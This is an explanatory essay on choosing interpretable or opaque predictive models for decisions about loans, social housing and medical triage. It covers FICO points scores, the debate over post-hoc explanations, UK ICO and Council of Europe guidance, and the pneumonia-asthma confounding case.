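# Choosing between opaque and interpretable models when people's rights are at stake

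## What is being chosen, and for whom it matters

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a person to estimate something not yet known, such as whether that person will repay a loan, return to court or respond to a treatment. Banks, courts, hospitals, welfare offices and employers use these estimates to make decisions about people, or to help an official make them. A model is interpretable if a suitably informed person can read and check its whole calculation, as with a short list of rules or a points score. It is opaque, or a black box, if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The choice would be easy if interpretable models always predicted as well as opaque ones, and much of the argument is about how often they do. The rest is about what people lose when nobody can show them how a result was reached.

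### From past cases to a decision

A developer trains a model on past cases, each with a set of features (the information the model takes as input) and a known outcome. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs closely fit those outcomes, and the developer then tests the model on cases kept out of training. One widely used example is the loan data that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released for a 2018 competition on explainable machine learning. According to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), the data cover 10,459 customers who asked for a home equity credit line of $5,000 to $150,000, with 23 features from anonymised credit bureau records. The outcome is whether the customer was ever more than 90 days overdue within 24 months.

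The trained model produces a score or probability, and someone has to choose a threshold to turn it into a decision. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a study of the same data, set the threshold to approve half of a reference sample, so its "declines" came from that rule rather than from a real bank. Moving the threshold changes who gets a loan without changing the model. A rejected applicant may therefore object to the estimate, the threshold, or both, but an explanation of the model addresses only the objection to the estimate.

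Researchers often compare models by AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the threshold. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, here a customer who defaulted, above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only ranking, so a model with a high AUC can still overestimate everyone's risk.

### One applicant, two models

Points scores are older than computers. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, trace them to Ernest Burgess's parole research of 1928, which gave each prisoner between 0 and 21 points. Their own algorithm builds such scores from data within minutes. One that it produced from the FICO data has five lines:

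| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Months since last credit inquiry: −8 or less (−8 marks a missing value) | −4 |
| Months since last credit inquiry: 0 or less | +2 |
| Satisfactory credit accounts: 12 or fewer | +2 |
| External risk estimate: 70 or less | +3 |
| External risk estimate: 79 or less | +3 |

A second table converts the total into a risk of default:

| Total | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
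|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 6.7% | 13.2% | 18.2% | 24.4% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 75.5% | 86.8% |

A hypothetical applicant has 10 satisfactory accounts, an external risk estimate of 74, and a last inquiry five months ago. Her accounts add 2 points, her risk estimate adds 3 because it is above 70 but below 79, and her inquiry adds none. Her total of 5 points corresponds to a risk of 50.0%. If the lender rejects everyone with a risk of 40% or more, she gets no loan.

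The percentages come from the logistic formula, risk = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Here f is (total − 5)/m, and m is a scaling number that the algorithm picks. The printed risks imply an m of about 2.66, so each extra point multiplies the odds of default by about 1.46. An ordinary logistic regression uses the same formula with unrounded weights.

The applicant can work out by hand that three more satisfactory accounts would bring her down to 3 points and 32.0%, below the lender's cutoff. Changing one's circumstances to get a better decision is called recourse. If she already has 13 accounts and the bureau missed three, she can show exactly how the mistake changed her score. Arguing that the decision was wrong is called contestation. Anyone with the table can also see that a missing inquiry date, coded −8, meets both of the first two conditions and so takes 2 points off the total. They can ask why a gap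 in the record should count in an applicant's favour.

The same application could instead go to an ensemble, a model that pools the outputs of many decision trees. For the FICO data, *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) reports an ensemble of 100 trees, each at most three yes-or-no questions deep, in which every new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Ensembles of several hundred trees are common. In each tree, the application follows a path to an endpoint with a number, and the model adds up the hundred numbers. Scoring one applicant takes up to 300 comparisons, and the whole model can contain up to 700 questions and 800 endpoints. Each step is simple, but changing one feature can redirect the path through dozens of trees, and the effect on the total depends on all her other features, so her only practical way to find out what would help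 is to run the program again.

This ensemble had an AUC of 0.796 on test data, and sparse readable models roughly matched it. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports 0.806 for a readable model that combines features into subscores, against 0.757 for a random forest, another kind of tree ensemble. Results varied by around 0.02 between test runs, so the difference between 0.806 and 0.796 means little. For these borrowers, at least, using a hundred trees did not visibly improve accuracy.

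### Complexity, secrecy and unfamiliar inputs

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. Disclosure solves only the second problem. If a lender published a model made of a hundred decision trees, it would still be opaque, whereas a five-line score would be opaque to applicants only if the lender kept it secret. Outsiders who study a complicated public model know which features it uses, but with a simple secret one they may not be able to submit test cases. Rudin adds that secrecy gives a model's owner a reason to make it complicated, because competitors can easily reverse-engineer a very simple model.

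A large model's decisions can still be easy to explain. Rudin describes a loan model made of hundreds of alternative grounds for refusal, one of them "at least four bad past trades" (a trade is a credit account). The full model might run to pages, but any single ground that applies to a customer is a complete and true reason for the refusal, so the lender needs to show only that one.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, list technical illiteracy as a further source of opacity, and it applies to a model's inputs as much as to its arithmetic. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, imagine a loan refused because the applicant's "character" was too low. That explanation is plainly worded but useless to anyone who does not know what "character" measures. The FICO points score has a similar flaw. Up to six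 of its ten possible points come from the external risk estimate, which is itself a consolidated score from the credit bureau, and the table does not show how that score is calculated. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* left out the external risk estimate.

### Degrees of readability

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines a model as transparent in the strictest sense if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in reasonable time. In a looser sense, a model is transparent if each part makes sense on its own. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) sorts readable models along these lines, with shallow decision trees in the strict class and models that add up a separate curve for each feature in the looser one.

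A regression with 300 features passes the looser test at best. A patient person could do the 300 multiplications, but nobody could hold them all in mind, and even a single weight can mislead. Lipton gives the example of flu risk, whose association with vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or weak immunity. The number of features can also grow quickly. Liu and colleagues split each feature in the FICO data at every value that occurs, which turns 23 features into 1,917 yes-or-no columns. A regression on all of them would belong to the same model family as the five-line score, but no applicant would read it to the end. Lipton concludes that no model family is readable by nature, and that a bulky rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

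*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomised experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. In the main comparison, everyone got the same apartments and predictions, but the display showed either two features or eight, with the model's workings visible or hidden. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. Those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst, below people who saw no workings, though the team had not planned that comparison in advance. Visible workings also made people less likely to correct a large error by the model on apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. That difference nearly disappeared when the experimenters pointed out the strange layouts in the text, which suggests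 information overload. Contesting a bank's refusal is not much like pricing a stranger's apartment, and a rejected applicant will probably read more carefully, but eight visible coefficients were already too many for some purposes in these experiments.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

When nobody can read the model itself, a developer can apply a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour ("risk rises with recent inquiries"), and a local explanation describes a single prediction ("this month's inquiry added most to your risk"). Some methods train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque model's outputs, and others give each feature a number for its contribution. The points score needs no separate method, because its table is the global explanation and an applicant can get the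 local one by filling in her own figures.

Any post-hoc explanation raises the question of fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces what the opaque model does. Rudin argues that fidelity can never be perfect, since a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model and make it redundant. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person cannot know it. Hall (2019), in *Guidelines for Responsible and Human-Centered Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, replies in effect that many methods work directly on the trained model instead of imitating it. This weakens the 90% argument, though such methods may still leave something out. Hall also insists that explaining a model does not make it a good one. In one demonstration, explanations of a credit card model showed that it relied far too heavily on the customer's most recent repayment,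 so Hall would not have trusted it even though it was explainable.

### The interests at stake

Someone refused a loan wants reasons, and Hall notes that two American credit statutes already require companies to send notices explaining many adverse decisions on credit, employment and insurance. Reasons also matter because records contain mistakes. Lipton argues that an explanation can help a person contest a decision only if it rests on claims that could be shown to be false, and if the decision can be changed when they are.

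Discrimination is harder for one person to detect. A model that never receives race as an input can still rely on features that correlate with it, and Lipton points out that high accuracy or AUC offers little assurance that it doesn't. When the state makes the decision, due process also requires it to tell people the case against them and hear their answer before taking away liberty or a benefit.

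People also have an interest in being judged by an accurate model. A model that misses a patient's tumour, or denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it, harms that person however clear its calculation is. This interest can conflict with all the others, and much of the dispute is about how often it does.

### The dispute

Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin's empirical argument is that simple and complex methods often perform about equally on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts rather than pixels or sound. Rudin reports that in a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. The theoretical argument is that many different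 models usually fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is probably interpretable. Rudin grants that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that some field may yet need a black box, but had not come across such a case in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice and finance.

Others think tested accuracy plus post-hoc explanation can be enough, and Hatherley and colleagues make this case for medicine. They argue that human experts' explanations do not reproduce their actual thought processes either, yet people rely on them. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system also highlighted the image regions behind its output. They would supply such explanations together with evidence of the system's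 reliability and its known weaknesses. They acknowledge that in other studies explanations increased over-reliance on the machine or left the human-AI team worse off.

Opaque models are sometimes more accurate than interpretable ones. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. In a thousand random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the opaque model would rank about 17 more correctly. A predictor rebuilt only from post-hoc explanations reached 0.895, so the explanations conveyed almost as much about the task as the additive model did. The paper adds that this does not settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit a model, contest its results and obtain recourse.

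Much depends on who receives the explanation. A radiologist can check a highlighted region against the scan and wants the same outcome as the patient. A rejected loan applicant has only the lender's account, and the lender wants the refusal to stand. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that in such settings the provider can pick a convenient explanation from many possible local explanations without anyone detecting it. Hatherley and colleagues concede a related point about insincere reasons. In their example, a manager rejects a proposal, citing lack of budget, but is really worried about their own position, so finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, an applicant who pays off a debt because an inaccurate explanation named it may still be refused.

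Rudin offers two possible rules. The stronger would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A defender of post-hoc explanation could accept the weaker rule without giving up anything, since anyone arguing for a black box because it is more accurate has to make that comparison anyway.

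## The United Kingdom's guidance on choosing an explainable model

British guidance closely resembles Rudin's weaker rule, which requires a comparison with readable methods. In May 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection in the United Kingdom, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining decisions made with AI*. According to the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti recommended such a framework in their 2017 review of the British AI industry, and the government commissioned it the following year.

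The ICO's *Task 3* advises an organisation choosing a model to consider the standards of its sector, the effect on people, the system it already has and the kind of data it will use. The organisation then looks at interpretable techniques, and turns to an opaque one only under certain conditions. The same steps apply whether it builds or buys the model, though a buyer may have to ask the vendor some of the questions.

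To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a council has 6,000 households waiting for social housing, and its officers rank them with a printed points table that covers overcrowding, illness and time on the list. A vendor offers to replace the table with an ensemble of 400 decision trees that ranks households by their predicted risk of losing their home within a year.

### Sector, impact and the existing system

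Developers look at what their sector demands before they compare techniques. In finance, the ICO observes, "rigorous justification standards" for credit and loan decisions largely require fully transparent systems. Someone refused a mortgage wants to know what counted against her, and the ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* adds that she will expect reasons that match established lending practice. In medicine, where a patient mostly needs the system not to miss a tumour, safety standards largely require extensive performance testing and validation.

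The ICO's consultation draft, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), gives two worked examples. In the first, a system that looks for cancer in scans might fail on unfamiliar images, so the hospital has to show that it is safe and accurate. In the second, a recruitment filter might learn to favour applicants from all-male schools, so the employer has to show that it is fair. Both organisations must also be ready to explain why the system reached its result and who is responsible, so the hospital cannot offer only the results of testing the system.

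A model's impact depends on its use as much as on its technique. The ICO contrasts a random forest that triages applicants at a licensing agency with one that triages patients in an emergency department. Developers have less need to devote extensive resources to making a model both accurate and interpretable when it is low-stakes, meaning that it does not directly affect people's lives or use sensitive social data. The council's model is not low-stakes, because a family that it ranks too low may spend years in an overcrowded flat. Applicants can also check their current points line by line, and they will expect reasons at least as specific from whatever replaces the points table.

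The existing system then serves as a baseline. The ICO suggests assessing both its performance and its interpretability, so that the organisation can weigh any gain from a complex model against the extra work of explaining it. On past cases kept out of training, the council's printed table has an AUC of 0.68 and the vendor's ensemble 0.77. But nobody had fitted the printed table to data. When a council analyst does so, the result is an eight-line points score with an AUC of 0.76, so nearly all the improvement came from using the records rather than from the ensemble's 400 trees. The council would have missed this if it had compared the vendor's product only with its old system.

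### Social data, medical data and phone location

The guidance divides data into two groups. Social data covers demographic characteristics, measurements of human behaviour, and social and cultural characteristics. The other group covers biological and physical data that do not refer to any of these. For social data, the ICO tells developers to prioritise an interpretable model and avoid black boxes, because bias and discrimination may arise. People can see which features an interpretable model uses and ask whether one of them stands in for race or sex.

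The ICO also bases its advice on how people respond to decisions. A bank customer refused a loan can change her spending and try again, and she may question whether the bank should have used a particular fact. The ICO expects a patient, who cannot change his genes, to be less likely to disagree with a diagnosis based on them and more interested in what it means for him and whether the system is reliable.

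The exception for physical data is narrow. More complex systems may suit biological or physical data if the purpose is only scientific insight, such as predicting protein structures, or operational functionality, such as steering a vehicle. The ICO's 2019 draft gave radiological diagnostics as its example of scientific insight, which was odd because a diagnosis is a decision about a patient. The current text has dropped that example. For high-impact or safety-critical uses of physical data, the ICO asks developers to weigh safety and performance heavily, which favours the more accurate model but doesn't exempt it from explanation. If a model uses both groups of data and directly affects individuals, developers should consider bias as well as performance. This applies to the council, which uses rent arrears and benefit histories alongside doctors' letters.

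The ICO calls sensor readings from a phone and text from social media unconventional data. It says developers should treat them as social data and choose readable models. Developers should also record in the metadata, the notes that describe each data field, what attribute of the person the data represent and how that attribute could figure in evidence-based reasoning. For instance, a lender that uses GPS location to assess credit risk should record what the location is supposed to indicate about the borrower.

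The council's vendor wants to use location data from the council's app to find people with no stable home. The metadata entry would read something like "number of different places where the phone spent the night in the last 90 days, as a sign of unstable housing". Writing this down makes it easy to see that a person who works night shifts at several hospitals, or who often stays with a sick parent, produces the same number. The council drops the feature and instead asks applicants where they have been sleeping. Applicants can answer this question and correct their answers later.

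### Readable techniques first, opaque ones on conditions

The ICO advises organisations to use techniques that are as interpretable as possible where the application allows. It argues that starting with a black box may waste effort, because interpretable models often perform very well and need no extra tools to explain them. Its table lists eleven broadly interpretable techniques, including logistic regression, generalised additive models, decision trees and rule lists. The four broadly opaque ones are ensembles, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines.

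Lipton would object to sorting models by family, and the ICO partly concedes the point by noting that the readability of regressions and trees depends on how many features they use. Its guidance is more useful in explaining why regulated sectors favour regression. A regression can be linear (each extra unit of a feature moves the result by the same amount), monotonic (increasing a feature always moves the result in the same direction) and sparse (it has few features). Monotonicity matters a lot to the council, since no family should drop down the list because its flat has become more crowded. The analyst can confirm that the model meets this requirement by reading the eight lines.

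The ICO accepts that interpretable models may not be feasible for classifying images, recognising speech or detecting anomalies in video, where inputs can have millions of dimensions. An organisation that wants to use an opaque model should consider the risks in advance and establish that both the intended use and its own capacity support responsible deployment. It also needs supplementary tools, such as the surrogate models and counterfactual explanations listed in the ICO's *Annexe 3*. These must provide a "domain-appropriate level of explainability", enough to mitigate the risks and give people meaningful information about the reasons for a result. The organisation should also record how it reached its choice.

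The ICO suggests fidelity as the goal for these tools. Because they only approximate the model, the organisation must also tell its staff and the people affected that the tools' explanations are incomplete. The 2019 draft required the organisation to recognise this limit, but not to disclose it. The disclosure is honest, but a housing applicant who is told that the reasons given are only approximate has little on which to base an appeal.

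The council has two analysts and no access to the vendor's code, so it cannot meet the condition on capacity. It would also gain little by trying, since a 0.01 difference in AUC means about ten more correctly ordered pairs of households in every thousand.

### Challenger models and the council's record

An organisation that rejects an opaque model for decisions can still use it to improve a readable one. The ICO found that some banks and insurers keep readable models for decisions about customers but increasingly run opaque "challenger" models beside them. They train the challenger on the same data and use it as a benchmark, or to discover which features and combinations of features matter. These discoveries can make the readable model simpler and more accurate, since one well-chosen combination may replace several weaker features.

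Organisations must document this use, justify any feature they take from the challenger, and say in the metadata what that feature represents. If the challenger's results enter actual decisions in any way, for instance because staff see them while deciding, the ICO wants the organisation to treat the challenger as a core production model and explain it to the same standard.

Suppose the council keeps the ensemble as a challenger and learns from it that rent arrears predict the loss of a home mainly when the household's income has recently fallen. The analyst adds a ninth line to the score for that combination and notes that it indicates a household that can no longer afford its rent. A manager then proposes showing housing officers the ensemble's ranking next to the points, as a second opinion. The council rejects the proposal because officers would see an opaque ranking when making decisions,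 and the council would have to explain that ranking to applicants.

The council's file ends with a short entry: "Nine-line points score adopted. Vendor's ensemble rejected for decisions: accuracy gain too small to justify reasons we could only approximate. Retained as challenger; officers do not see its output." The file also records the three AUCs, the reason for leaving out phone location, the source of the ninth line, and who is responsible for checking explanations.

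The decision was easy partly because of the numbers invented for this example. If the ensemble had reached 0.85, it would have correctly ordered about 90 more pairs in every thousand than the eight-line score, and more families at real risk would have moved up the list. The ICO would still have advised the council to prioritise a readable model for social data, but it gives no way to work out how much accuracy to give up for one.

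### Medical data with a social history

The ICO warns that bias can arise in biological and physical data, for example when the people in a dataset do not represent the people on whom doctors will use the model. That warning weakens the division more than the ICO admits, because whether a feature carries social bias depends on how it got into the file as well as on what it measures. Two of the council's applicants might have equally severe asthma, but one has a regular doctor who writes letters and the other has moved too often to have one. The model receives a medical fact about the first applicant and a blank for the second, and the blank reflects her access to care rather than the state of her lungs.

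The argument from changeable data is even weaker, because it treats recourse and contestation as the same thing. A patient who cannot change his genes has no recourse, but he can still contest the diagnosis by arguing that the laboratory mixed up two samples or that the result does not support it.

The ICO's division has some merit, however. A readable formula would not by itself reveal that a hospital had trained its model on too few patients of one ethnic group. Comparing error rates between groups could, and that is a kind of performance testing, which medicine demands anyway. The division is a tolerable reminder of which problem to look for first, but it is too crude a rule for deciding who may use a black box, especially since many clinical models also use demographic data such as age or sex.

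### Measuring "domain-appropriate" explainability

The ICO offers developers one number for judging a surrogate model, R², which is the share of the variation in the opaque model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. An R² of 1 is a perfect match. R² summarizes average fidelity reasonably well, but it is not much use for judging how closely the surrogate matches the opaque model for a particular applicant.

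Suppose the vendor's ensemble gives each of the 6,000 households a score out of 100, and the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even a surrogate with an R² of 0.95 would have a typical error of about 4.5 points, which is the standard deviation times the square root of the unexplained share (20 × √0.05). Near the middle of the list, where scores are closest together, an error of that size corresponds to about 530 places. A family could therefore get an explanation for a position several hundred places from its real one.

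R² also does not measure whether anyone understands the explanation. An organisation could test that by asking people to predict the model's output, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices. The ICO asks for accounts that are "plausible, accurate, and easily understandable" (the 2019 draft did not include "accurate") but sets no test or pass mark. In practice, the organisation that wants the opaque model also decides whether its explanations are good enough. A vendor will probably decide that they are, because it wants to sell the model.

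### Legal force after the 2025 Act

The ICO says the guidance describes good practice and is not a statutory code of practice. A council that skipped a step would not break the law by that alone, but it would still have to comply with data protection law. *Reflecting on the first year* (Hackston, 2021) reports that the ICO consulted 56 organisations and concluded that the guidance was having a material impact on those that took part. They found it too long, and parts of it of little use to small firms. Hackston does not say how many chose a different model because of it.

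The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the ICO put the guidance under review as a result. The ICO says all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. The 2020 selection procedure is still on its website. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026) reports that regulations requiring the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making took effect on 12 May 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected the code before the end of the year. In October the ICO was still collecting evidence on AI agents for the code, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. In mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

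The ICO has promised that the code will cover explainability, bias and redress, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That leaves open whether the code will keep the preference for readable models. Until it appears, the 2020 procedure remains advice. The ICO has also consulted on separate draft guidance about automated decisions, which discourages "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms", as Inside Privacy reports. This is sensible advice for a letter to an applicant, but it concerns how organisations describe a model, not which one they choose. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice* reports that the ICO also plans guidance for public bodies that buy AI tools, which would help a council facing a persuasive vendor.

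### What the Council of Europe asks

The Alan Turing Institute also contributed to a second procedure, HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI systems. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2022) is the proposal, drafted for this intergovernmental human rights organisation, from which HUDERIA grew. HUDERIA is not binding either. Ministers approved the general method in February 2025 and its detailed list of risk factors a year later, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*.

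The questions in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) start at an earlier stage than the ICO's. Developers first consider what else could meet the need besides an AI system, particularly if the underlying problem is one of social policy. The housing council would have to acknowledge that it has too few homes and that ranking applicants won't add any. If the system replaces an older one, developers check whether they have identified and dealt with the old one's flaws. The council's printed table, for example, gave points for time on the list, which rewards people who knew early on that they could apply.

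The Council of Europe also asks whether the sector, or the data drawn from it, contains patterns of discrimination, without separating social from biological data. This works better for the asthma letters than the ICO's two groups, because the council has to ask about unequal access to doctors whatever kind of data a letter contains.

HUDERIA offers less direction on the choice of technique, though. Developers consider whether the system uses methods that are "inherently hard to fully explain, predict or verify". If so, people may be unable to challenge its outputs, its behaviour may be unstable, and it may fall short of what the sector requires or expects. HUDERIA treats these risks as greater if the organisation cannot produce surrogate models or feature importance analyses, or has no safeguard for human intervention. It does not tell developers to try a readable model first. A local council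 that had already chosen the ensemble could note the risk, commission a surrogate, assign an officer to review the results and go ahead with the ensemble.

The Council of Europe and the ICO also disagree about which models are hard to explain. The Council of Europe's examples include probabilistic models, "such as Bayesian models", but the ICO lists Naïve Bayes among its readable techniques. Naïve Bayes is a simple method that combines the evidence from each feature into a probability. The housing council's nine-line score also produces a probability, so an official who read HUDERIA literally would flag it along with the 400 trees.

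## Pneumonia risk: a transparent model reveals a dangerous rule

The ICO expects medicine to rely largely on performance testing, but a test cannot detect a fault that the test cases share with the training cases. The best-known example comes from an American project of the mid-1990s on cost-effective health care. Its members wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, where care costs far less.

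The team trained several kinds of model, including one that people could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that learned if-then rules from hospital records. One rule classified patients as low risk if they were under 23 and had enough oxygen in their blood. Another rule gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

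### A real pattern, dangerous to act on

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatics in the records did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care that had kept earlier asthmatics alive. This is an example of confounding, in which something missing from the model, here the treatment, affects the outcome and tends to accompany one of the features.

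*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. To apply the results to home treatment, the team had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They acknowledged the assumption and explained that the ideal study, which would assign some severely ill people to stay at home, would be unethical. The assumption fails for patients with asthma. The 4,352 test patients also came from the same hospitals as the 9,847 training patients, so using the asthma pattern would have improved a model's test results.

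The story rests mainly on Caruana's later account. Caruana worked on the project, but its papers of 1995, 1997 and 2005 list asthma among the features without mentioning the rule. The cause is also less certain than most retellings suggest. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-wrote, says only that researchers "suspect" that earlier care produced the effect. Earlier care is still a much more likely explanation than asthma protecting people from pneumonia.

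### Why the team rejected the neural network

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Nobody had seen the asthma rule inside a network, but the team reasoned that a network trained on the same records must have learned it too. The team knew of several ways to fix this, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics. But according to Caruana and colleagues, the team rejected the networks because it could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home.

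The team used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was a single negative weight, which a person could change to zero or a positive number.

Caruana and colleagues report that this choice lowered AUC by up to 0.09, from 0.86 for the network to 0.77 for the regression. Those figures come from a second, smaller dataset, and they overstate how much accuracy was lost by using a readable model. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, trained eleven models on 1,601 patients and tested them on 686. The models predicted a broader outcome that included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. The best network scored 0.863 and the regression 0.774, but the same regression method had scored 0.829 with only 800 training cases. The team suspected that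 feature selection had failed on the full training set. A list of 35 readable rules scored 0.851, and the difference from the network was not statistically significant.

On the 14,199 inpatients, the network's lead over regression was only about 0.02. The 1997 comparison also measured error rates for the mistake that mattered most, predicting survival for someone who then died. The eight models' rates were all within one percentage point of each other. A difference of one point is large when most of the rates are below 3%, but the test set was too small to confirm most of the differences.

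### One curve per feature

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same inpatients with a generalised additive model that also allowed for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points to add or subtract for each value of one feature, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, which a person can read from a coloured grid. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

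The algorithm learns the curves by boosting, which means adding many small corrections in sequence. It starts with every curve flat at zero and compares the predictions with what happened to the patients. It then fits a very small decision tree to the errors, using only age, and adds a fraction of that tree to the age curve. Next it recalculates the errors and does the same with another feature, cycling through all the features many times. This produces many trees for age, but because each depends only on age, they add up to one step-shaped curve. The trees in an ordinary boosted ensemble mix several features, so they cannot be combined into one curve per feature.

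After fitting a curve for each feature, the algorithm searches the remaining errors for pairs of features that matter jointly. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035 possible pairs. The final model kept 10 of them, so it had 56 graphs in total. The team repeated the training on 100 resampled versions of the data and averaged the results, which also gave each curve rough error bars.

They tested the method on a second problem as well, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. That dataset had 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 features, and about 9% of the patients came back. The AUCs were as follows:

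| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs therefore matched or beat both opaque ensembles. The table doesn't include a neural network, but one with a lead of 0.02 over regression would have an AUC of about 0.86 for pneumonia, level with the additive model. Most of the additive model's lead over regression came from its finer curves. For the regression, doctors had divided each continuous feature into ranges, with ten for age. When the additive model used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

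The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so nobody will read all of it. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much each contributes to a patient's score, and say that fewer than 100 usually matter for any one patient. Sorting makes the model readable for one patient at a time, which is enough for a patient to question a result but not for someone to audit the whole model.

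### One patient's score

A hypothetical 45-year-old man has pneumonia and asthma. The baseline of −2.197 corresponds to a risk of 10%, and the published age curve gives −0.27 for people under 50. The other two values are invented, because the paper shows the size of the asthma term only in a small graph. In this example, asthma contributes −0.30 and all his remaining terms together contribute −0.55.

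| Term | Model as trained | Asthma term deleted | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 | −2.197 |
| Age 45 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| All other terms | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| Total | −3.317 | −3.017 | −2.717 |
| Risk of death | 3.5% | 4.7% | 6.2% |

The last line applies the logistic formula from the loan example to each total. If the hospital treats everyone with a risk below 4% at home, it would send him home using the model as trained, but admit him after either edit.

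Deleting the term is simple because the algorithm shifts every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. Removing one therefore doesn't change the average score. But nobody can tell from the records which of the two edited figures is closer to the truth, since they contain no asthmatics whom doctors left at home. Deleting the term scores the man as if nobody knew about his asthma. Redrawing it at +0.30 replaces a misleading estimate with a doctor's judgement, which may be good, but no data support that particular number.

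### Reading and editing the curves

A clinician reads a curve by comparing its shape with what medicine would predict. The pneumonia model's age curve is flat until 50, reaches zero at about 70 and climbs to +0.35 at 86, much as a doctor would expect. It also has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's insurance or activity around 67, and that doctors may have treated patients over 85 differently, though the jump at 86 may just be noise. As with asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, possibly because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern.

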